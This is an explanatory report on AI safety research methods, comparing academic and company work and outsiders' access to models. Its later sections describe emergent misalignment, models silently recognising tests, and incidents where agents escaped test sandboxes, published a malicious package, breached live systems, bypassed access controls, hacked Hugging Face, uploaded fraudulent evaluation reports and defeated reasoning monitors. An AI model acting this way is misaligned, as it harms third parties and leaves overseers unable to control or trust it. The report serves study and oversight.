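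It is hard to establish who funded conformal prediction. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed the framework between 1996 and 1999, partly from ideas Vovk had met as a student of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in Moscow. Angelopoulos and Bates tell this history in some detail but name no funder. Public money probably paid some of the salaries. A company supported at least one recent contribution, *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with the problem of changing data. Most of the work for it took place during an internship at the reinsurer Munich Re.

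The Washington Post used conformal prediction to estimate the uncounted votes on the night of the 2020 US presidential election, and free software makes the method easy to apply. The language-model work from 2025 and 2026 is still mostly at the research stage. Conformal prediction suits outside researchers much better than the other two methods because it needs only a model's outputs and some labelled examples. A university group can therefore apply it to a frontier model without seeing the model's internals.

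### Randomized smoothing

A change to a photograph that no human would notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers proposed many defences, but others broke most of them. Randomized smoothing was meant to end this cycle by providing a provable guarantee. Earlier researchers had introduced the technique, but in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest guarantee possible for it without further assumptions about the classifier.

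The method takes an ordinary classifier, an image and a noise level σ. It makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. It also returns a radius *R*. No change to the image smaller than *R* can alter the winning label, whatever the attacker tries. If pA is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label and pB is the share that get the runner-up, then

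*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are about 1.28 and −1.28, and a quarter of their difference is 0.64. On the scale Cohen and colleagues use, an attacker limited to a total change of 0.64 could change one pixel by 163 of its 255 brightness levels, or a thousand pixels by about 5 levels each. Spread over every value in a standard ImageNet photograph, the same total change is less than half a level per value.

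The guarantee holds because a small change to the image moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes when the cloud moves. In the example above, even that classifier would give the winning label at least 75 per cent of the votes after a change of length 0.3. At 0.64, the label's share could fall to 50 per cent, so the guarantee ends. Because the argument covers every possible classifier, it applies to networks of any size, which made the method very attractive in 2019.

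The method reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, the team could guarantee correct answers within a radius of 0.5 for 49 per cent of test images, using a classifier that got 67 per cent right when nobody had tampered with the images. At a radius of 3, the guaranteed share fell to 12 per cent. Certifying an answer also takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate pA exactly, so the team estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per image and left a chance of up to 0.1 per cent that the radius was wrong. A prediction without a certificate needed only a hundred copies and 0.15 seconds.

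The method is hard to apply to language models mainly because it assumes an attacker who starts from a legitimate image and alters it only slightly. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a crime can make much larger changes, such as rewriting the request from scratch, putting it in a story, translating it or spreading it over several conversations. Small edits can also change what a text means, whereas small changes to pixels usually leave an image's content the same. Deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, for example, and a model that then gave the same answer as before would be wrong.

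The mathematics also extends beyond noise on images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) applies it to attacks that corrupt some of the labels in a model's training data. This is closer to a real worry about language models, because their developers cannot check all the text they train on. But no major language-model product in 2025 or 2026 appears to rely on a smoothing certificate, and few companies could afford the 100,000 runs of the model needed for each answer.

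The method came from Carnegie Mellon, but a grant from the Bosch Center for AI, part of the German engineering company, supported Cohen, and Kolter also had a post there. The paper is a good example of academic research, but its acknowledgements list no government grant, so they give no basis for crediting public funders.

### Neural-network verification

Verification starts with a trained network, a range of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. For an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the property might be that the network never advises a left turn when another aircraft is close on the left. The verifier either proves that the property holds for every input in the range, finds an input that violates it, or runs out of time. Ordinary testing can also find violations, but it can't prove that there are none.

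Most verifiers pass bounds through the network one layer at a time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2, and the next layer adds them. A verifier that tracks only the ranges calculates that the total lies between −4 and 4. But x₂ cancels out, so the total is 2x₁, which always lies between −2 and 2. The verifier would therefore fail to prove that the total stays below 3, even though it does.

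Better verifiers avoid this by writing each bound as a formula in the original inputs, which preserves such cancellations. This is harder for steps in the network that are not simple sums. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so its graph is a bent line. The verifier encloses that line between two straight ones and carries both forward. Each enclosure makes the bounds a little looser, and this looseness builds up over the network's layers.

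When the final bounds are too loose to give an answer, the verifier splits the problem, for example by halving the input range or by treating a particular ReLU's on and off cases separately, and computes tighter bounds for each piece. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on the leading tool, describes how a graphics chip can process tens of thousands of pieces at once. This helps a lot, but each round of splitting can double the number of pieces. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

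An annual competition shows what this can achieve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 tools from 11 teams, up from eight teams the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, proving that the property held in 1,982 and finding a violation in 1,182. The table gives the sizes of some of the networks.

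| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | Classifies sentences that users send to a chatbot | 4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft on turns to avoid collisions | 13,000 |
| ViT | Classifies small images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 |
| ml4acopf | Predicts how to run a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 |
| TinyImageNet | Classifies images into 200 categories | 3.6 million |
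| VGGNet16 | Classifies full-size photographs | 138 million |

VGGNet16 is an image classifier from 2014. The benchmark built on it dates from 2022, and four years later it is still the largest network in the competition. Several open-weight language models now have about a trillion parameters, some 7,000 times as many. The vision transformers are a more informative comparison, because language models are transformers too. These language models have about 13 million times as many parameters as the vision transformers, from which the α,β-CROWN team had removed layers to make them verifiable. The vision transformers classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly.

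Work on small language models has run into the same limits. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies BERT-tiny, a miniature version of a 2018 language model, on the task of judging whether a film review is positive. The team had to alter the model before a version of the CROWN software would run on it. Their own method gave meaningful bounds on a model with 265,000 parameters.

More hardware can close only a little of this gap. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs fills about 4 gigabytes of a graphics chip's memory before the verifier has stored any of its own calculations. When they split the work between two chips, each needed half as much memory, but in deeper networks they had to go back to the crude ranges, and in the deepest one they tried, the bounds were off by more than 700. A second technique cut peak memory on wide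 networks by 34 to 39 per cent without changing the bounds. These savings are useful for verifying an aircraft component but far too small to matter for a frontier model.

Training a classifier to be easy to verify also makes it less accurate. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, contributed classifiers trained this way. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one of them was right 83.5 per cent of the time, but α,β-CROWN could prove that it would stay right under very slight changes for only 66 per cent of the images. With changes four times larger, a similar classifier's accuracy was 57 per cent and its provable accuracy was 35 per cent.

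The benchmark closest to chatbots, safeNLP, illustrates what verification can and can't cover. One of its two datasets consists of ways a user might ask whether they are talking to a machine, which European law requires a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other concerns medical questions. Its proposers used a language model to turn each sentence into a list of 30 numbers and trained a tiny network to classify the lists. They then generated typos and paraphrases of each sentence and drew the smallest box containing all the resulting points. Verification tools must prove that every point in the box gets the same label. The proof covers the tiny network and the box, but not the language model that produced the numbers or any paraphrase that lands outside the box. The proposers suggest using such a classifier as a filter in front of a larger system, which seems about right.

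A proof is also only as trustworthy as the program that found it. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. They eventually want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none on that list. It settled 3,108 tasks, 56 fewer than the winner, and a team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Doctoral students spent years building most of its competitors. A company's product can now do much of the programming that a grant for verification software would otherwise pay for. But the bounding methods that Vibecheck combines came largely from earlier academic research.

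The competition organisers acknowledge funding from the US Air Force, five NSF grants, a DARPA programme and the German Research Foundation. Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the cloud computing. Industrial interest comes more from makers of physical products than from chatbot companies. Collins Aerospace, for example, supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft part will last, because it wants to show aviation regulators that such networks are safe.

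### Proofs about the system around the model

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is based on the idea that it may be possible to verify what a frontier model produces even if nobody can verify the model itself. For example, a large model might design a controller for a power grid and write a proof that the controller is safe. A small, trusted program would then check the proof. The checker would reject a bad proof even if the large model were error-prone or deceptive, so the model's size would not matter.

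ARIA funds a project by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham on "supermartingale certificates", a kind of proof that can be hard to find but easier to check. The basic version assigns a number, zero or more, to every state the system could be in. The number must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any state it must not rise on average at the next step. By a standard theorem in probability, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then no larger than the number at the start. For example, if a power grid starts in a state with the number 0.02, the chance that it ever reaches a blackout is at most 2 per cent. Finding suitable numbers may take enormous effort, but to check them, a program only has to compare each state with the ones that can follow it.

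The proof applies only to a mathematical model of the grid. If the model leaves out ice on the power lines, there may still be a blackout even though the proof is valid. ARIA has therefore asked its theory teams for ways to represent several kinds of uncertainty, and for models that deliberately allow for more behaviour than the real system will show. A controller that is safe in such a model is also safe in reality, provided the model includes everything that can happen.

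The power-grid benchmark in the verification competition illustrates how difficult this is even in a favourable case. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Los Alamos National Laboratory could take their safety properties from textbook physics and engineering: power in must equal power out at every junction, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits. But they created the test cases by varying the demand for electricity, and they acknowledge that the variation "does not exactly match physical laws", so the test cases only approximate what might happen to the grid.

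For decades, the labour of writing machine-checked proofs confined formal verification to a few critical products. AI systems now write long proofs of this kind cheaply, so that obstacle is disappearing. The hard part is now specifying what to prove. A checker can confirm that a controller keeps the voltage between two limits, but it can't confirm that those limits are right. The problem is worse for chatbots, because nobody has a formal definition of honest medical advice or of manipulation to base a proof on. ARIA's early spending on languages for describing the world and stating requirements therefore looks well judged, and certainly better than paying mathematicians to write proofs by hand would have been. Its current call for work on cybersecurity also makes sense, because software has more precise requirements than most of the world does. ARIA has yet to achieve its aim of getting this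 work used in real infrastructure.

The NSF wanted its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program to prevent failures such as models reporting unjustified confidence in unfamiliar conditions, or competently pursuing the wrong objective, which is close to a concern of alignment researchers. The funded projects tended to be more practical. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) describes one by Nikolai Matni and George Pappas at the University of Pennsylvania, who planned to make a four-legged robot safer by alternating between design and use. In the design phase, they would train the robot against the worst conditions they could foresee. In use, the robot would detect situations outside its training and collect data for the next round of design. They also wanted a theory of which data are most useful for safety, since a robot learns more from one slip on a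 patch of oil than from hours of walking on flat ground.

Matni said he was willing to lose a few robots. That is reasonable for a university laboratory, but the approach is poorly suited to systems whose first serious failure could do great damage.

### Does neighbouring research count?

Most of the people who developed these methods were not trying to control AI systems more capable than humans. People have long disagreed about whether their work helps with that problem anyway, and the answer affects how much credit public funders deserve. In 2020 the researcher Gavin Leech argued that the academic contribution was probably large. Leech compared academics in neighbouring fields with the small community working explicitly on the safety of very advanced AI. Much of that community was connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most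 good. The community included the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, but perhaps a third of its work took place at universities, so Leech's comparison doesn't exactly match one between public and company research.

Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, while a survey of the dedicated safety community's work in 2019 had covered about 110 researchers. Leech argued that even if only a small fraction of the academics' work was relevant, and each unit of it was worth 80 per cent less than dedicated work, their total contribution could be comparable to the dedicated community's. To estimate that fraction, Leech added research on making AI more capable that also helps with present-day safety to research on present-day safety itself, then multiplied the sum by the share of present-day safety work that carries over to very advanced systems.

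The estimate depends heavily on how much present-day safety work carries over to advanced systems, as some made-up figures show. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, 90 per cent of their work is on capabilities, 5 per cent of that capabilities work also helps present-day safety, and another 2 per cent of their total work is directly on present-day safety. About 6.5 per cent of their work then bears on present-day safety. If a tenth of that carries over to advanced systems, it is equivalent to the work of 585 researchers, or 117 after the 80 per cent discount, which is slightly more than the dedicated community. If only a hundredth carries over, the discounted figure is about 12. Leech acknowledged this sensitivity and gave the academic contribution a very wide range.

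Critics mostly accepted that some overlap existed but disputed its size. One gave Leech about a 30 per cent chance of being roughly right, but thought that alignment needs focused attention and that people working on other problems will seldom solve its core difficulties by accident. This critic guessed that the dedicated community had done around 70 per cent of the valuable work, which would imply a much larger discount than 80 per cent. The critic also pointed out that Leech had listed nine relevant academic contributions from two decades, then two from the dedicated community in a single year that seemed more important.

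Someone who was putting AI models into hospital radiology departments raised another objection. Models that fail on unfamiliar data were a huge problem there, and every company trying to sell such models had strong commercial reasons to fix it, so on this view a lot of work on robustness would happen without public money or philanthropy. This is a fair challenge to funders, but it applies less to work on guarantees, because a company can sell a model that usually works without being able to prove anything about it.

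Leech later wrote that the numbers were probably wrong but the argument was sound. So far, the three families of methods support the critics more than Leech, at least on direct use. Verification doesn't work on models of the relevant size, smoothing protects against a kind of attacker that chatbots seldom face, and conformal prediction works on any model but loses its guarantee when conditions change. Safeguarded AI has the best chance of proving Leech right, because it could turn decades of academic work on proofs into a safeguard for systems that nobody can verify directly. A commenter had already raised the main difficulty in one of the original replies, arguing that formal methods would be of little use for alignment until someone could formally define an aligned system. That problem remains even though proofs have become easier to produce.

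## What can company labs learn that outsiders cannot?

Company labs can observe their own systems' failures more closely than anyone else can, though they too have no formal definition of an aligned system. A developer has its models months before the public does. It controls their training, keeps records of what people do with them, and can change the product when something goes wrong. Outsiders see some of this when a company decides to share it.

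How much the extra access helps depends on the question. Outsiders discovered one surprising failure that researchers at OpenAI then studied with internal access, so the two kinds of research can be compared fairly directly.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 Python coding tasks with answers that contained security holes. The models wrote insecure code, and they also gave malicious answers in conversations unrelated to code, an effect now known as emergent misalignment.

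*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later study of the same effect, found it strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. Secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did insecure code presented as teaching material, so the security holes can't be the whole cause. The models seem to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would quietly give users insecure code they hadn't asked for.

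None of this needed special access. OpenAI sold fine-tuning of GPT-4o to its customers, and anyone could download the Qwen model.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained models on bad advice as well as bad code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 prompts on other subjects. When a user wanted money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

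Outsiders could have done this much through the same fine-tuning service, but the next experiments relied more on OpenAI's internal access. For internal testing, the company has versions of its models that were never trained to refuse harmful requests. One such version of GPT-4o became misaligned to a similar degree, so the refusal training had neither caused the effect nor protected against it.

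The team also used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and a grader scores them. They rewarded o3-mini, a small reasoning model, for wrong answers. It became broadly misaligned even though it learned only from the scores and had no bad examples to copy. It sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. This time the version without safety training was substantially worse, so the reassuring result from GPT-4o may not hold for every kind of training.

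To find out how fine-tuning had changed GPT-4o internally, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a list of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. They measured the activity of each of its 2.1 million features on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They then added these one at a time to the internal state of the original GPT-4o and found ten that made it misbehave without making it incoherent. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and reducing it in the misaligned copies suppressed the bad behaviour.

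The feature could give a developer early warning. When the team mixed right and wrong health advice, the usual tests detected misalignment once a quarter of the data was wrong. For code, they detected it only at three quarters. The feature's activity had already risen substantially when 5 per cent of the data was wrong and the test score was still zero. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Another 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples in each, brought the misalignment score down to 0.1 per cent. (That is 140 examples, though Wang and colleagues give 120.) Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, brought it down to 0.5 per cent.

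The team acknowledge that this was a favourable case. They knew what the failure looked like before they searched for it, they had prompts that triggered it, and the fine-tuning had been brief. Finding an unknown problem in a model after months of training would be much harder.

Outside researchers also learned a lot without access to GPT-4o's internals. Wang and colleagues describe simultaneous work by Turner and colleagues, who reproduced the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time while remaining 99 per cent coherent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues found that separately trained misaligned models converge on nearly the same internal direction. The later 2026 study extracts the persona direction before any model has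 been made misaligned, and compares it with random directions. This is better evidence that the persona already existed than finding it in a model that is already misaligned.

The outline of the mechanism, then, did not depend on company access. OpenAI's team added evidence that it operates inside a widely used commercial model, and a measurement the company could use in its own training runs. (The case compares kinds of access and shouldn't count for or against public funding.)

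### Models before release

Company researchers also don't always study their own company's models. Shone and Dunlap, a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme and a colleague at the company, argued in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a network's individual neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had thought. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's open-weight model, pushes the model towards the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The usual automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't mention John. They looked instead at what neurons add to the output, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

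*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) again used open-weight models. Neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, and detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the job. An outside group could have done all of this, and one had already done similar work. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that neurons give as compact a description of a model's workings as sparse autoencoders do. The team included Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce, a non-profit.

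Outsiders can't tell whether such results hold for the models most people use. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) made this complaint about similar work by the company Goodfire, but expected at least some of those findings to carry over. Anthropic could check whether the results hold for Claude.

A better example of what a developer can do is a method that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which starts with two copies of the model under study. One learns to describe the model's internal state in ordinary words, and the other learns to rebuild that state from the description. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction and does not require the description to be true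 or even readable. Still, on three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative as training went on.

In the audit of Opus 4.6, the method picked up cases in which Claude seemed to recognise a test but did not say so. Someone who could read only the model's answers would have no direct sign of this. Such recognition matters for every test of reliability, because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. The team supported the finding with other methods, which was necessary because the descriptions can be wrong. They also released their code, with trained versions for popular open models, so outsiders can now use the technique on other models, but outsiders could not have used it on Opus 4.6 before that model's release.

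Internal access may become more valuable if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because people who can read only the text will miss more of it. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from its long-term aim of fully reverse-engineering networks towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

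### Records of real use

Laboratory tests cover only failures that somebody thought to test for. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to find other failures in past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow this. The models pick out conversations in which the user's mood got worse, judge whether ChatGPT did something to cause it, quote the evidence, and group the failures into themes.

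Some of the failures they found would be hard to anticipate. A user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked where its epicentre was. ChatGPT named a different earthquake, based on out-of-date sources, and stuck to its answer when the user objected. Another user waited hours because ChatGPT had said it would work in the background, which it could not do. In another conversation, ChatGPT misread an ambiguous request and wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user reported losing all their data.

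Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a breach of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. Sheahan checked whether the method could detect known differences between models from the conversations alone. It correctly found that GPT-5 came across as less warm than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements. In a separate test, GPT-5's judgements matched human experts' labels better than those of the older o3, which did better than o1, so the method has become practical only recently.

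It can miss failures that users don't notice, though, because someone whom ChatGPT flatters or convincingly misinforms may leave the conversation in a good mood. Sheahan also gives no rate of breaches, so readers can't tell from "twice as likely" how often ChatGPT breaks its rules. Even so, academics have very little comparable evidence. Of the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted, fewer than one in a hundred drew evidence from deployed systems.

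### Incidents, and what companies changed

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. It found them by reviewing 141,006 test runs. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

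The search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August while collecting material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and Claude found no other case as serious. Nobody outside Anthropic could have run that search, but the company found the fourth incident only because it was preparing for an outside review.

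Anthropic analysed the incidents at length in September. The worst involved Claude Mythos 5, which was supposed to attack a fictional company. It reached the real internet and spent most of its 1,881 actions trying to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter a security company's live database.

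In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation, but it withdrew that explanation in September. Its staff had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident, and the copies classified 79 per cent of them as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly identified the evidence as coming from real systems only about 1 per cent of the time.

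The staff also edited the evidence in front of the model and reran it from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88 per cent of reruns, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when it read an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the upload in 22 per cent of reruns. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90 per cent of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier.

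Anthropic calls this biased reasoning combined with recklessness. The experiments are persuasive on recklessness, because the model's stated view of its surroundings changed a great deal while its actions hardly changed. The evidence about the model's internal state is weaker, as Anthropic acknowledges. An outsider with the published transcript and enough access to Mythos 5 could repeat the reruns, but would need more than that to read the model's internal state.

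Only the developer could take the next step, looking for a cause in the training. Anthropic found biased reasoning in some training runs, but it did not become more common during training, and no single root cause emerged. Adding more training exercises aimed at alignment did reduce biased reasoning on a separate evaluation. This is the most useful kind of result a company can produce because it connects a change in training with a change in behaviour, but it doesn't establish what went wrong with Mythos 5.

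In a simulated version of the PyPI scenario, the older Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models always wrote that they were in a simulation before doing anything harmful. They were right, so the lower figure may not predict what they would do on the real internet.

Anthropic also checked which of its safeguards would have caught the original incidents, and a company can act on such findings at once. Its new live monitors reliably blocked this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because its reasoning led them to classify the events as not real.

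OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most dated from May or June, and the company learned of many months later. In one case that OpenAI classed as critical, an agent bypassed the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, after questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. An automated grader marked some of the resulting answers correct. Rewarding a model for breaking rules teaches it to break them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has argued that this kind of reward probably led to the Hugging Face attack in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked the company, which hosts AI models.

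OpenAI says it has since cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading, and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning. In the most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, one of the graders tried to upload fraudulent reports on an evaluation.

### What companies leave out

On 4 September, a group led by the Nightingale Collective reported finding roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and said it hadn't disclosed it because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds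 after report exposed another incident*.

That judgement may have been sincere, but it let the company decide which of its own failures were worth hearing about. Repeated, similar incidents are also informative because they are evidence that a problem persists. Within two weeks OpenAI had published six more cases, the first under a new reporting framework, according to Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026).

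The framework is voluntary. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws wouldn't cover these events. The EU's code for AI developers gives them five days to report a serious security breach and fifteen to report serious harm, but the reports go to authorities and are not made public. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that thousands of posts on a dormant wiki don't clearly fit either category.

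Companies have nevertheless disclosed much that they could have withheld. Anthropic replaced a flattering explanation with an unflattering one and published the transcript that supports the latter. OpenAI released its own investigation of the Hugging Face attack on the same day as reports from two independent firms, though Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that some matters remained undisclosed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reviewed Anthropic's 186-page risk report for August 2026 in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He had begun as a sceptic of such reports and came away moderately reassured because Anthropic had revealed alarming things it "did not have to disclose", provided that the company was not silently omitting the worst.

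Outsiders can't check that condition from the disclosures alone. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list that an outside evaluator compiled mostly from public reports, warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so its admissions are credible. The absence of a report is much weaker evidence that nothing happened, and a count of 19 published cases can't show how often agents misbehave.

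Ordinary research is even harder to judge, because an unpublished study leaves no edit history for outsiders to find. Strauss and colleagues found a fall in Google DeepMind's output, which may suggest that the company is withholding studies, but their finding covers all generative AI research. In Finke's later count, the safety share of DeepMind's papers had risen slightly, so DeepMind may have held back only its work on capabilities. Readers have more reason to be cautious when a company reports that its own remedy works, because it can choose which remedies to write up.

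## What access do publicly funded researchers have to frontier models?

Outside researchers who doubt a company's claims about its model can repeat the company's experiments only as far as their access allows. Researchers usually distinguish black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs) from white-box access (reading and changing the model's internals). In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add a grey-box level for partial access, such as seeing output probabilities or training the model further on one's own data.

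These labels are coarse, and the uses of each kind of access are easier to see with a concrete question, such as whether a chatbot gives reliable advice about drug doses.

### From the chat window to the logs

A university group could start with the public product, for the price of a subscription. It would be testing what patients see, with the company's hidden instructions and filters in place, but typing questions by hand is slow.

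A paid interface, or API, lets a research group's software send thousands of questions, vary the wording and count the errors. If the model recommends a dangerous dose once in 1,000 answers, the group needs about 3,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen at least once. The results can't be assumed to apply to the company's own chatbot because, as Strauss and colleagues point out, many of the guardrails in a company's app may be missing when another firm uses the same model through the API. These tests also cover only a tiny share of possible inputs. Charnock and colleagues note that black-box methods have been unreliable for finding backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only in response to a hidden trigger.

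Researchers can need far fewer samples if they can see a model's output probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. Suppose the correct dose of a drug is 50 mg, and the model gives "50" a probability of 0.999 and "500" a probability of 0.001. Researchers who can see these probabilities can find the dangerous answer in a single query. This works best for short answers, because a model that reasons at length first may arrive at a different dose each time, and researchers would still have to sample its reasoning. Companies have a reason to hide these probabilities, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's architecture.

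With fine-tuning, the group can find out what a model can do when it no longer refuses, and how easily further training spoils its behaviour. For example, it could check whether a model's dose advice gets worse after a hospital trains it on its own letters. Betley and colleagues needed only this kind of access to discover emergent misalignment. However, a company that sells fine-tuning can reject training examples it considers harmful, which rules out some informative experiments.

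Internal activations are the numbers a model computes while processing a question. They might show that the model represents children and adults differently even though its answer doesn't reflect the difference, or that it has detected that the question is a test. According to Charnock and colleagues, attacks that alter these numbers can bring out dangerous behaviour that questioning the model does not reveal.

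Someone who has a model's weights, its trained parameters, can do all of this indefinitely without asking permission. A company can also let outsiders read activations through an interface without giving them the weights, which stay on its servers.

With access to the training data, the group could look for the source of a wrong answer, perhaps an outdated guideline that many websites had copied. It could also check whether its test questions were in the data, in which case a good score means little. Charnock and colleagues describe several degrees of disclosure, from a list of excluded sources to controlled searches of the dataset.

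The group needs logs of real use to learn what patients ask and how they respond to a wrong answer, though the logs won't record whether patients took the tablets.

The table shows researchers' access to frontier models in late 2026. Its entries on closed models rest partly on *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which found in January that grey-box and white-box access for outsiders was "highly limited". The researcher programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe do not offer deeper access.

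| Access | Closed frontier models | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Anyone in a supported country | Anyone, where a firm offers one |
| Paid interface | Customers; before release, some governments and chosen evaluators | Customers of any firm that hosts the model |
| Output probabilities | Company staff; limited for outsiders | Anyone who can run the model |
| Fine-tuning | Company staff; customers for some models | Anyone with enough hardware or credits |
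| Internal activations | Company staff; very rarely outsiders | Anyone who can run the model, or use a shared service |
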